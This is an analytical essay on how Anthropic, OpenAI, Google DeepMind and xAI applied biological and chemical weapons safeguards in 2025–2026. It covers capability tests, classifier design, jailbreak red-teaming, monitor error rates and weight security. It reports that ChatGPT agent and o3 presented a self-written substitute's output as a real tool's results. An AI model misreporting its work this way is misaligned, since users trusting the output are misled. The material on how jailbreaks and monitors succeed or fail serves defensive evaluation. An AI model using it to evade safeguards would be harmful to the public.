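Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which a model must fail for the company to be confident that it is safe, from "rule-in" tests, which would show that it has crossed a threshold. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, so high scores did not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the troubleshooting questions, so that test could no longer give confidence that a model was safe.

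Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the virology tasks, which was above Anthropic's own rule-in threshold. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the company's claim that it had made no finding, but it was the best of five attempts, and the score on the other task fell short. Anthropic said the results increased its concern but did not treat them as proof. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

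Nearly all of this evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic did not publish the results. The first ASL-3 classifiers also targeted only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons.

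Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had better ones. Their judgment seems right to me only if one accepts, as Anthropic's policy did, that doubt should count against releasing a model without protections.

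Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter than the system card. He told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (quoted in Garrison Lovely, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, 2025).

### How the classifiers work

Claude already had refusal training under ASL-2, but anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. Anthropic's advisers thought that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

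Anthropic's main defence was a system called Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers had described in January 2025 (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*). They first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, a classifier tends to block too much.

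A language model without safeguards then writes many example questions and answers for both lists. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, and disguise some with known jailbreak methods, so that the training data includes the same request in many forms. They add ordinary harmless conversations, then train language models on the whole collection to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. When a new danger appears, they can change the lists and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting real ones.

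One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates from the tokens so far the probability that the full answer will be harmful. In training, the researchers penalise errors in this estimate at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a dangerous answer early. If the estimate goes above a set level, the system cuts the answer off.

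Under vetted access, Anthropic can exempt an organisation from the classifiers if it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the company's usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt customers and can switch the classifiers back on.

### How well the classifiers worked, and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifier-protected model, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found one that drew out answers to all ten test questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built one that was less restrictive and needed less computation. In automated tests, the new version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% for the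 model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

The strongest robustness result and the overhead figures therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge on chemical weapons, in which human attackers did better. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

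Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with different classifiers from those in either system. It warned that these production classifiers were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. In automated tests before release, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful past attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had survived the 3,000 hours. These are good figures, but a test made from known attacks is little evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

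A jailbreak matters most if it gives a novice real help, so Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. It divided them into three groups of eight. People using a model without safeguards did significantly better than people with only the internet. People using a model with safeguards and a jailbreak written by an expert did about as well as the internet group, even though they got an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently got past the classifiers but made the model much less useful. With such small groups, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might not degrade the answers as much.

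The average refusal figure understates the effect on biologists. Most people never ask Claude about viruses, so the refusal rate can rise by 0.38 percentage points across all traffic but by much more among the people who do. In one experiment, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of the questions in a set that included advanced but harmless biology, and 21.5% after the company retrained them to resist new attacks.

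Anthropic later greatly reduced the computing power the system needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate check on prompts with a classifier that evaluates each answer together with its question. This was harder to fool but used about 50% more computing power than the previous system. They then added a simple first check that reuses calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. This check screens every conversation with almost no extra computation and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

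The final version needed less than a fortieth as much computing power as the more demanding one, and about 1/27 as much as the earlier generation. It flagged 0.05% of real conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert attackers had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

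Keeping the classifiers after their computing overhead had fallen required much less conviction than switching them on, so it is weaker evidence of a company's motives. A company that accepts nearly a quarter more in computing costs to protect its model is making a substantial sacrifice. Anthropic described the overhead of the version it launched in May 2025 only as "moderate", so the exact amount is uncertain, but it was probably far higher than in 2026.

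### Finding and repairing failures

Anthropic expected people to get past the classifiers and designed the rest of the system to detect when they did. Besides monitoring past conversations, it hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

The company also pays people to report jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced that it had begun testing the new classifiers this way before launch. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 and rose with the quality of the jailbreak. Anthropic calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours would earn about $520 an hour from the top reward, and hoped this would compete with what a criminal buyer might offer.

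Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations on it, then train a new classifier on them. It tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the older attacks cut the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. An attack unlike earlier ones might require a redesign lasting weeks or months.

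Even with these safeguards, Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks might be available on as many as one in every five to ten days. That is a surprisingly large allowance for protections against mass-casualty weapons, but Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need help for weeks, so a jailbreak that worked for only a day would be of limited use. Anthropic admitted it was unsure of this assumption. A novice might get a good plan in one afternoon and carry it out without further help.

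The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic wrote this standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it. It took the standard to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that the standard could also mean protection against every route, or complete protection against the likely ones, but argued that the burden of this would far outweigh the benefit, which may well be true.

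### Protecting the weights

For ASL-3, Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. For example, staff computers would run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed additional review. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, near the low end of the 5 to 10% that the policy had anticipated.

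An employee who wants access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights without a second person's approval.

The other control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A large model's weights are very big files, so stealing them means moving an unusual amount of data. If the limit is low enough, the theft takes so long that security staff can notice and stop it, even when the thief has already broken into much of the network. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them to that level over time.

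Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded from this goal governments that target Anthropic specifically and about ten private groups with comparable resources. It reasoned that Claude would not make such capable attackers much more dangerous. This reasoning doesn't cover a government that leaks the weights or loses them to someone else, but Anthropic considered it unlikely that stolen weights would become widely available without its noticing and acting.

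### The change eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The only substantive change was to a footnote. The old text had explicitly excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

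The footnote defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access. A basic insider is an employee with neither. The revised standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic called the revision minor and published it with a list of changes. It said in the ASL-3 report that it would keep strengthening its defences against insiders, and the rule requiring a second person's approval already hindered a lone thief. Anthropic kept its protections against these employees but stopped promising that those protections would meet the standard.

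A commenter on Lovely's article complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements, and a reply linking to Lovely's own posts called this a more significant retreat than the one the article was about. The timing supports the complaint. Anthropic probably doubted it could meet the old standard by launch day, though this is an inference from the dates. In 2023 the company had promised to delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models. Narrowing the standard meant it did not have to find out whether that promise applied. The change is some evidence that the launch schedule influenced the safeguards, even though Anthropic was adding protections that nobody had ordered.

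### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely's article concerned a different promise, made in Anthropic's first policy, to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to stop Anthropic from building ever more dangerous models while putting off the next set of limits. Lovely argued that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without keeping the promise, and had not plainly mentioned dropping it in its main list of policy changes.

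An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under the October 2024 revision, the levels described sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

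This last reply has some merit, since Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, had added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the specific tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that the current policy did not include them. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If precautionary activation does not count as reaching a level, a company could postpone its obligations for as long as its tests remained inconclusive.

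Judging by the system card, Anthropic seems to have sketched the next safety level, ASL-4, without finishing it, which is less than it had promised in 2023. It did run tests for ASL-4, and reported that Claude Opus 4 was far below that level. A bioengineering expert who spent two days with the model thought it unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree, and the model clearly fell short on four of six computational biology tasks. But Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 danger as preliminary, and one of its tests, on creative biology, had no clear pass mark. Lovely pointed out that the only penalty for breaking the 2023 promise was damage to the company's reputation.

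## What did OpenAI switch on with ChatGPT agent, and on what evidence?

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and work through long tasks by itself. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Under that label, OpenAI monitored every conversation, made refusals stricter and banned people who sought help with weapons. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI added these safeguards without finding that its model had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's decision is harder to explain than Anthropic's, because on most biology tests the agent did little better than o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the High label.

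### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework three months before the launch. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has two levels, High and Critical. The 2023 version had four, but OpenAI dropped the lower two because it had found no practical use for them.

A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The help counts only if it lets the person do more than they could have done with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Like Anthropic's first policy, this baseline excludes rival chatbots.

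A model has Critical capability if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the pathogens that American health authorities rank as most dangerous. It also qualifies if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

The 2023 version also rated a model High if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI now counts such help only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is extremely dangerous. It also stopped formally tracking persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks. For the nuclear and radiological risks, it reasoned that a bomb-maker needs classified knowledge and scarce materials, and that nobody can study the problem properly outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

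A model rated High needs protections against misuse before release and stronger security for its weights. These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework lists many possible safeguards, but only as examples. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what protections would be adequate.

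This replaced the 2023 rule that a model must score "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls rerunning the capability tests on a protected model a flawed approach, and assesses each safeguard separately. That seems right, since a model that refuses every test question would score low even if anyone could jailbreak it. But the new rule relies on somebody's judgement instead of a pass mark.

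OpenAI makes the judgement itself. A committee of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The leadership can also act without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. The framework is therefore a weak constraint on a chief executive determined to launch. But because OpenAI's leaders could have declined the High label, it is somewhat better evidence of what they wanted.

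### The clause about careless rivals

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, reasoning that its own protections prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards, and share information to prove it.

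OpenAI had a possible occasion to use the clause almost immediately. xAI published no safety information when it released Grok 4, about a week before ChatGPT agent came out. Testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents, according to *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, from the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. The biosecurity group SecureBio later compared Grok 4 with o3 on four biology tests. Grok 4 was slightly ahead on two and behind on the other two, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

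OpenAI did not announce that it was loosening its safeguards with either ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It may not have been entitled to loosen them, since nobody had established that Grok 4 had High capability. OpenAI could still have used Grok 4 as a partial excuse, but it added protections instead.

### A label planned in advance

In April, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had placed o3 below High in every category. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, said the company expected upcoming models to reach High. OpenAI executives told reporters the same thing, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

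OpenAI had already put early versions of the protections on o3 and other models below the threshold, and was using them to improve its monitoring software and its procedures for human review. The board's safety committee had reviewed the plan. OpenAI later disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been trying to get past the biological safeguards since May.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of the model, explains the decision as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was a little better. OpenAI argued that several recent improvements could together bring a model to High even if each looked minor alone. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that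 compares each model only with the previous one might never find an improvement large enough to worry about.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, was blunter than the system card, saying that "the risk is very real" and that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He thought an unprotected agent could give advice closer to a subject expert's, but conceded that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to do severe harm.

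### How the agent compared with o3

Most of the capability tests used a version of the agent trained not to refuse, and nearly all the tests concerned biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially worse than chemical ones and uses the biology results as a guide to both.

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested the agent by hand. They found that it performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, where it did better. They thought some of the new abilities would be particularly useful to a malicious person. The table combines their results with OpenAI's own test results, all from the system card.

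| Test | Size | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert biology questions that need a literature search | 10 questions | 4 correct; o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Practical virology | 15 hard and 10 control questions | Like o3, answered the controls and failed the hard ones |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens; molecular biology | 10 questions each | Worse than o3, after an apparent change in how the agent worked |
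| Obtaining a pathogen | Not given | Partial success; avoided an error that had stopped earlier models |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 350 questions | No better than earlier models |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 108 questions | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |

The first result, which Transformer singled out, is the most striking but is weaker than it looks. SecureBio chose those ten questions because o3 usually got them wrong and because the answers were buried in particular publications. This selection guarantees a low score for o3 and favours a model built for web research. The result is fair evidence that the agent could find facts that o3 couldn't, but it is a poor measure of the general gap between the two.

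The pathogen task took place entirely on a computer. Full success would have shown a reliable way for a malicious person to obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, which OpenAI did not name. The agent completed only part of the task. In another task, it failed to install a protein design tool, wrote its own substitute, and presented the output as the real tool's results, which would mislead a novice who trusted them. o3 had done much the same after similar failures.

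OpenAI also had seven outside specialists spend three to five hours each with the agent without safeguards. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, and thought it might compress days of research into minutes. They expected graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience to benefit most. They thought beginners would still be limited by their lack of practical skill, and some of the agent's mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months. A separate group of experts found that the agent gave no significant help in designing new threats, so it was not close to the Critical level.

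These differences seem too small to explain why o3 was below the High threshold in April and ChatGPT agent was treated as above it in July. OpenAI's readiness to deploy safeguards had changed more than its models had. Under the framework, labeling o3 High would have required OpenAI to have the full protections working before release, and in April it was still developing them. By July it had tried them out on o3's users.

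Perhaps o3 did fall short, and OpenAI applied the label early because it was prepared. Or perhaps o3 was already close enough to deserve precautions, and OpenAI held off on the label until it would no longer delay a launch. OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card what o3 lacked, and its own argument about small steps makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. OpenAI's decision looks similar to Anthropic's, since Anthropic had also decided to protect its next top model before it had the test results.

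### The novice study

OpenAI ran a study with novices, but it tested ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

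On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent (38 people) and 50.5% with it (48 people). On anthrax, it was 37.8% without (48 people) and 36.9% with (33 people). OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and it tested whether the benefit was larger than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations. A modest benefit is still quite possible, particularly for abrin.

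The agent may have known too little to help, or its safeguards may have stopped it from helping. OpenAI would have needed a third condition, with an unprotected agent, to tell which. Anthropic's planning trial had given novices an unprotected model, so it is better evidence about capability, while OpenAI's study better shows what help an ordinary customer could get, at least with an hour of written questions. In June, OpenAI had said it was also investing in laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks.

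### The protections, from refusals to outside attacks

OpenAI began by describing in detail how someone might make a weapon from a known respiratory virus and which steps a model would help with most. Its advisers expected an attacker to need the model for weeks or months, and Anthropic assumed the same. The High threshold concerns novices, but OpenAI decided to guard against helping experts as well.

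OpenAI then sorted biology requests into three groups. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests for help with weapons work that has no legitimate purpose, such as disguising a DNA order to get past screening. It trained the system to give only high-level answers to requests for detailed help with designing, growing or modifying biological agents that reproduce themselves, which a vaccine researcher might also need. It trained the system to answer requests for general explanations normally.

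This refusal training did not prevent every unsafe answer, so the other layers have to catch the rest. Experts with biosafety-related doctorates wrote prompts meant to defeat the training, and the agent answered 87.9% of them safely, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not rate High. On a second set of prompts, closer to what real users ask, the agent answered 96.9% safely.

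The next layer is a two-stage monitor that checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer into one of the three groups and determines whether the user may see it. The fast stage presumably saves a good deal of money, since most requests have nothing to do with biology. Anthropic adopted a similar cheap first check in 2026.

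| Stage | Recall: share of target content caught | Precision: share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor therefore missed about one in six of the dangerous examples, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between the second and third groups, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. The failure rates of the two layers, 12% for refusals on the hardest prompts and 16% for the monitor, can't be multiplied to show that only about 2% of attacks would get through. The figures come from different sets of prompts, and a competent attacker looks for a trick that works on both layers at once.

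The next safeguard after the monitor is account enforcement. Software and human specialists review conversations, ban people who try to make a biological threat, and in extreme cases may tell the police. OpenAI tested this by running two days of its own red-teamers' traffic through the system. It flagged every active red-teamer for review, and staff banned them all. People who spend whole days attacking a chatbot are probably easier to notice than someone who spreads a few careful questions over several accounts.

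Sixteen outside red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of the safeguard layers, but none past all of them. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one monitoring step, though it judged the agent more resistant than comparable models.

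The UK AI Security Institute was the most successful at breaking the safeguards. OpenAI gave it material that attackers would not have, including the monitor's private reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which suggests the company cared about more than appearances. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI fixed all seven before the release and planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing. Transformer called the British work the first case it knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. CAISI also had early access.

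### GPT-5 inherited the classification

OpenAI released GPT-5, its new main model, on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High from the start, on even weaker evidence than it had for ChatGPT agent. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it was applying the label mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable updates.

OpenAI applied High protections to GPT-5 even though SecureBio found it about as good as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. On SecureBio's main virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. On OpenAI's new test of fixing laboratory mistakes, based on 52 unpublished protocols, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point. OpenAI seems to have settled on a policy of treating its leading reasoning models as High.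 It was still applying the label in 2026, to GPT-5.5 and a related life-sciences model.

GPT-5 used the same two-stage monitor, which OpenAI did not test again. Refusal training did slightly better on the experts' prompts, at 92.1%. The larger change was that OpenAI also sold GPT-5 through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. When a dangerous question arrives through the API, OpenAI often can't tell whether it comes from the customer or from one of the customer's users. OpenAI introduced a field for customers to label each user, and said it might cut off customers who declined to use the field after repeated harmful requests. It also reserved the right to hold back answers until the monitor had finished checking them. OpenAI screens traffic even for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

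These measures cause friction between OpenAI and its business customers, so they are stronger evidence of commitment than protections on a single new feature. How much stronger is uncertain, because neither system card gives the cost of the monitors or the number of customers affected.

The protections on GPT-5 were good but had known weaknesses. Nineteen biologists attacked the API for a total of about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information of practical use for weapons, and said the monitor would have blocked all three. In a public contest, 277 of 28,367 attempts produced good jailbreaks of the model, and the monitor would have stopped nearly all of those too. But the UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI was still fixing this vulnerability when it published the system card on launch day.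 It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and been banned.

### A safety case that depends on the safeguards

OpenAI wrote in its April framework that its models had so far been safe to release because they were too limited to do enough harm, even without safeguards. It could no longer say that confidently about biology with ChatGPT agent, so its case for releasing the model had to rest on the safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged the change on launch day in posts reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. She wrote that preparedness had until then meant analysing capabilities and planning safeguards, but that safeguards had now become "an operational requirement".

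The new argument is more fragile because a model that might have the knowledge to make a weapon needs safeguards that work every day against people trying to defeat them. A clever prompt wouldn't get much help from a model without that knowledge. The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can keep a jailbreak working for the weeks or months it would take to make a weapon. OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release, but argued that finding one would be hard, that users who tried would risk a ban, and that its bounty programme and monitoring would uncover public jailbreaks quickly.

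Banning people works only if they can't easily come back. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection, but the system card describes measures against repeat offenders without reporting any such test. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but thought the most critical question might be how quickly the company could detect and stop malicious users in practice.

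The security of the model's weights is even harder to judge. OpenAI's framework requires High security controls for a High model, but the system card covers this in one short paragraph, much of it repeated from the June announcement. OpenAI lists access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring and a programme against insider threats, but never plainly states that it has met its High standard. It does say that it activated the "associated safeguards", which may or may not include security.

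Outsiders would struggle to tell if OpenAI failed to meet its security standard. The standard consists mostly of general good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, installing software patches promptly and outside audits, and OpenAI did not specify which attackers the controls must stop. Anthropic had named the groups it aimed to keep out and the groups it did not, so outsiders could notice when it narrowed the first list. The GPT-5 system card, released three weeks later, repeated OpenAI's security paragraph almost word for word.

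## Did other developers do the same?

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all kept or added safeguards against chemical and biological weapons after January 2025, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Of the five, only Google and Meta reported a model whose abilities set off a warning under their own rules, and some published far more evidence than others. Developers that let anyone download their models have a harder problem, because classifiers and account bans don't work once a model runs on somebody else's computer.

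### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its mid-2025 definition, a model reached the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) level if it could make someone with few resources substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event than they would be without generative AI. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to act.

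Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which tests several lines of reasoning at once, was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google announced this in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Google did not know whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added protections as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI had reasoned the same way.

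Google based the alert mainly on the judgement of 15 experts, eight of them its own, who tried to get the model's help with every stage of an attack. They then estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Google did not publish the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how large an improvement the experts expected. Independent testers found that Deep Think planned better than earlier models but still made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

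Google's safeguards resembled its competitors'. It blocked dangerous answers, limited how quickly people could send requests, and searched past conversations for misuse. Human reviewers, including weapons specialists, checked what the software flagged, and Google could then disable the account. Google said its security for model weights already met the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which was all its framework required for this threshold.

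Google published no figures on how well its safeguards worked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of four developers, found "almost no information" about Google's safeguards and criticized the company for not even specifying that it used classifiers to block bad outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI did much better in the comparison, although the author thought neither had published a fully valid safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe to release. Google had a safety case, but only its internal safety council reviewed it.

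### Late paperwork and a moving threshold

Google had already drawn criticism that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was coming. A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published it, apparently breaking promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April but left its dangerous-capability results for a later report.

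Google said it had tested the model before release, and nothing suggests that it hadn't. Its lapse was in reporting the results. That is less serious than skipping the tests, but reporting is also what one would expect developers to neglect first once the federal government could no longer demand the results. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also been late with the documentation for its Deep Research product.

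In September 2025 Google rewrote its CBRN threshold. A model now meets it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in particular scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold therefore depends on how much damage would probably follow rather than on what the model knows. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think never reached the critical level. The report also found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

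Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some laboratory biology questions and about as well on virology. Google still placed it on the safer side of the threshold, probably in part because of the new definition. The change is defensible because expected harm is what matters, and quiz scores are a poor guide to it. Google's experts also found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail to act on. But outsiders can check a test score much more easily than an estimate of expected harm, and Google called its own estimates highly uncertain.

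Google kept its weapons safeguards even though it could have cited its own framework to justify removing them and no federal rule required them. This is the best evidence of commitment in its record. Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than its predecessor, and the evidence would be stronger if Google had said how much of the increase came from the safeguards.

The alert went off again a year later, for a model in Google's cheaper line that was released in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that in both scenarios tested, some experts obtained accurate, usable information for the whole path to an attack. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average expert did only modestly well and some details emerged only when an expert steered the conversation. Google released the model with updated safeguards.

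Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, had told Axios that July, for *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, that the company "would not be launching" a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations. Google still decides whether a model has reached that level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the April 2026 update, welcomed its new thresholds and higher security standard but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Google has at least become more open about the safeguards themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, separately assessed how well they cover CBRN requests and resist jailbreaks.

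### xAI started later and published less

In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft safety framework, and the important numbers were missing. For a test of practical virology, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave the limit as "X%", with 15% as an example and the average expert's score of 22.1% for comparison. The company said it intended to set the actual limits later and to build adequate safeguards into its Grok models before general release.

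xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). It published the report and a finished framework about six weeks later, on 20 August.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets the company's limit for chemical and biological misuse: a model is acceptable if it answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. This threshold is strange because it measures behaviour, so a model that could design a pandemic would pass as long as it refused to. OpenAI had dropped a similar rule in April 2025. A low answer rate is still worth having, but it mainly shows that the model refuses the questions xAI thought of, worded in the ways xAI thought of.

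xAI also said it had installed filters for biological and chemical weapons requests. Even without them, it said, its models answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% when the tester used a jailbreak. The comparison of four developers called these claims dubious, and pointed out that xAI had not explained what the filters were or how good they were.

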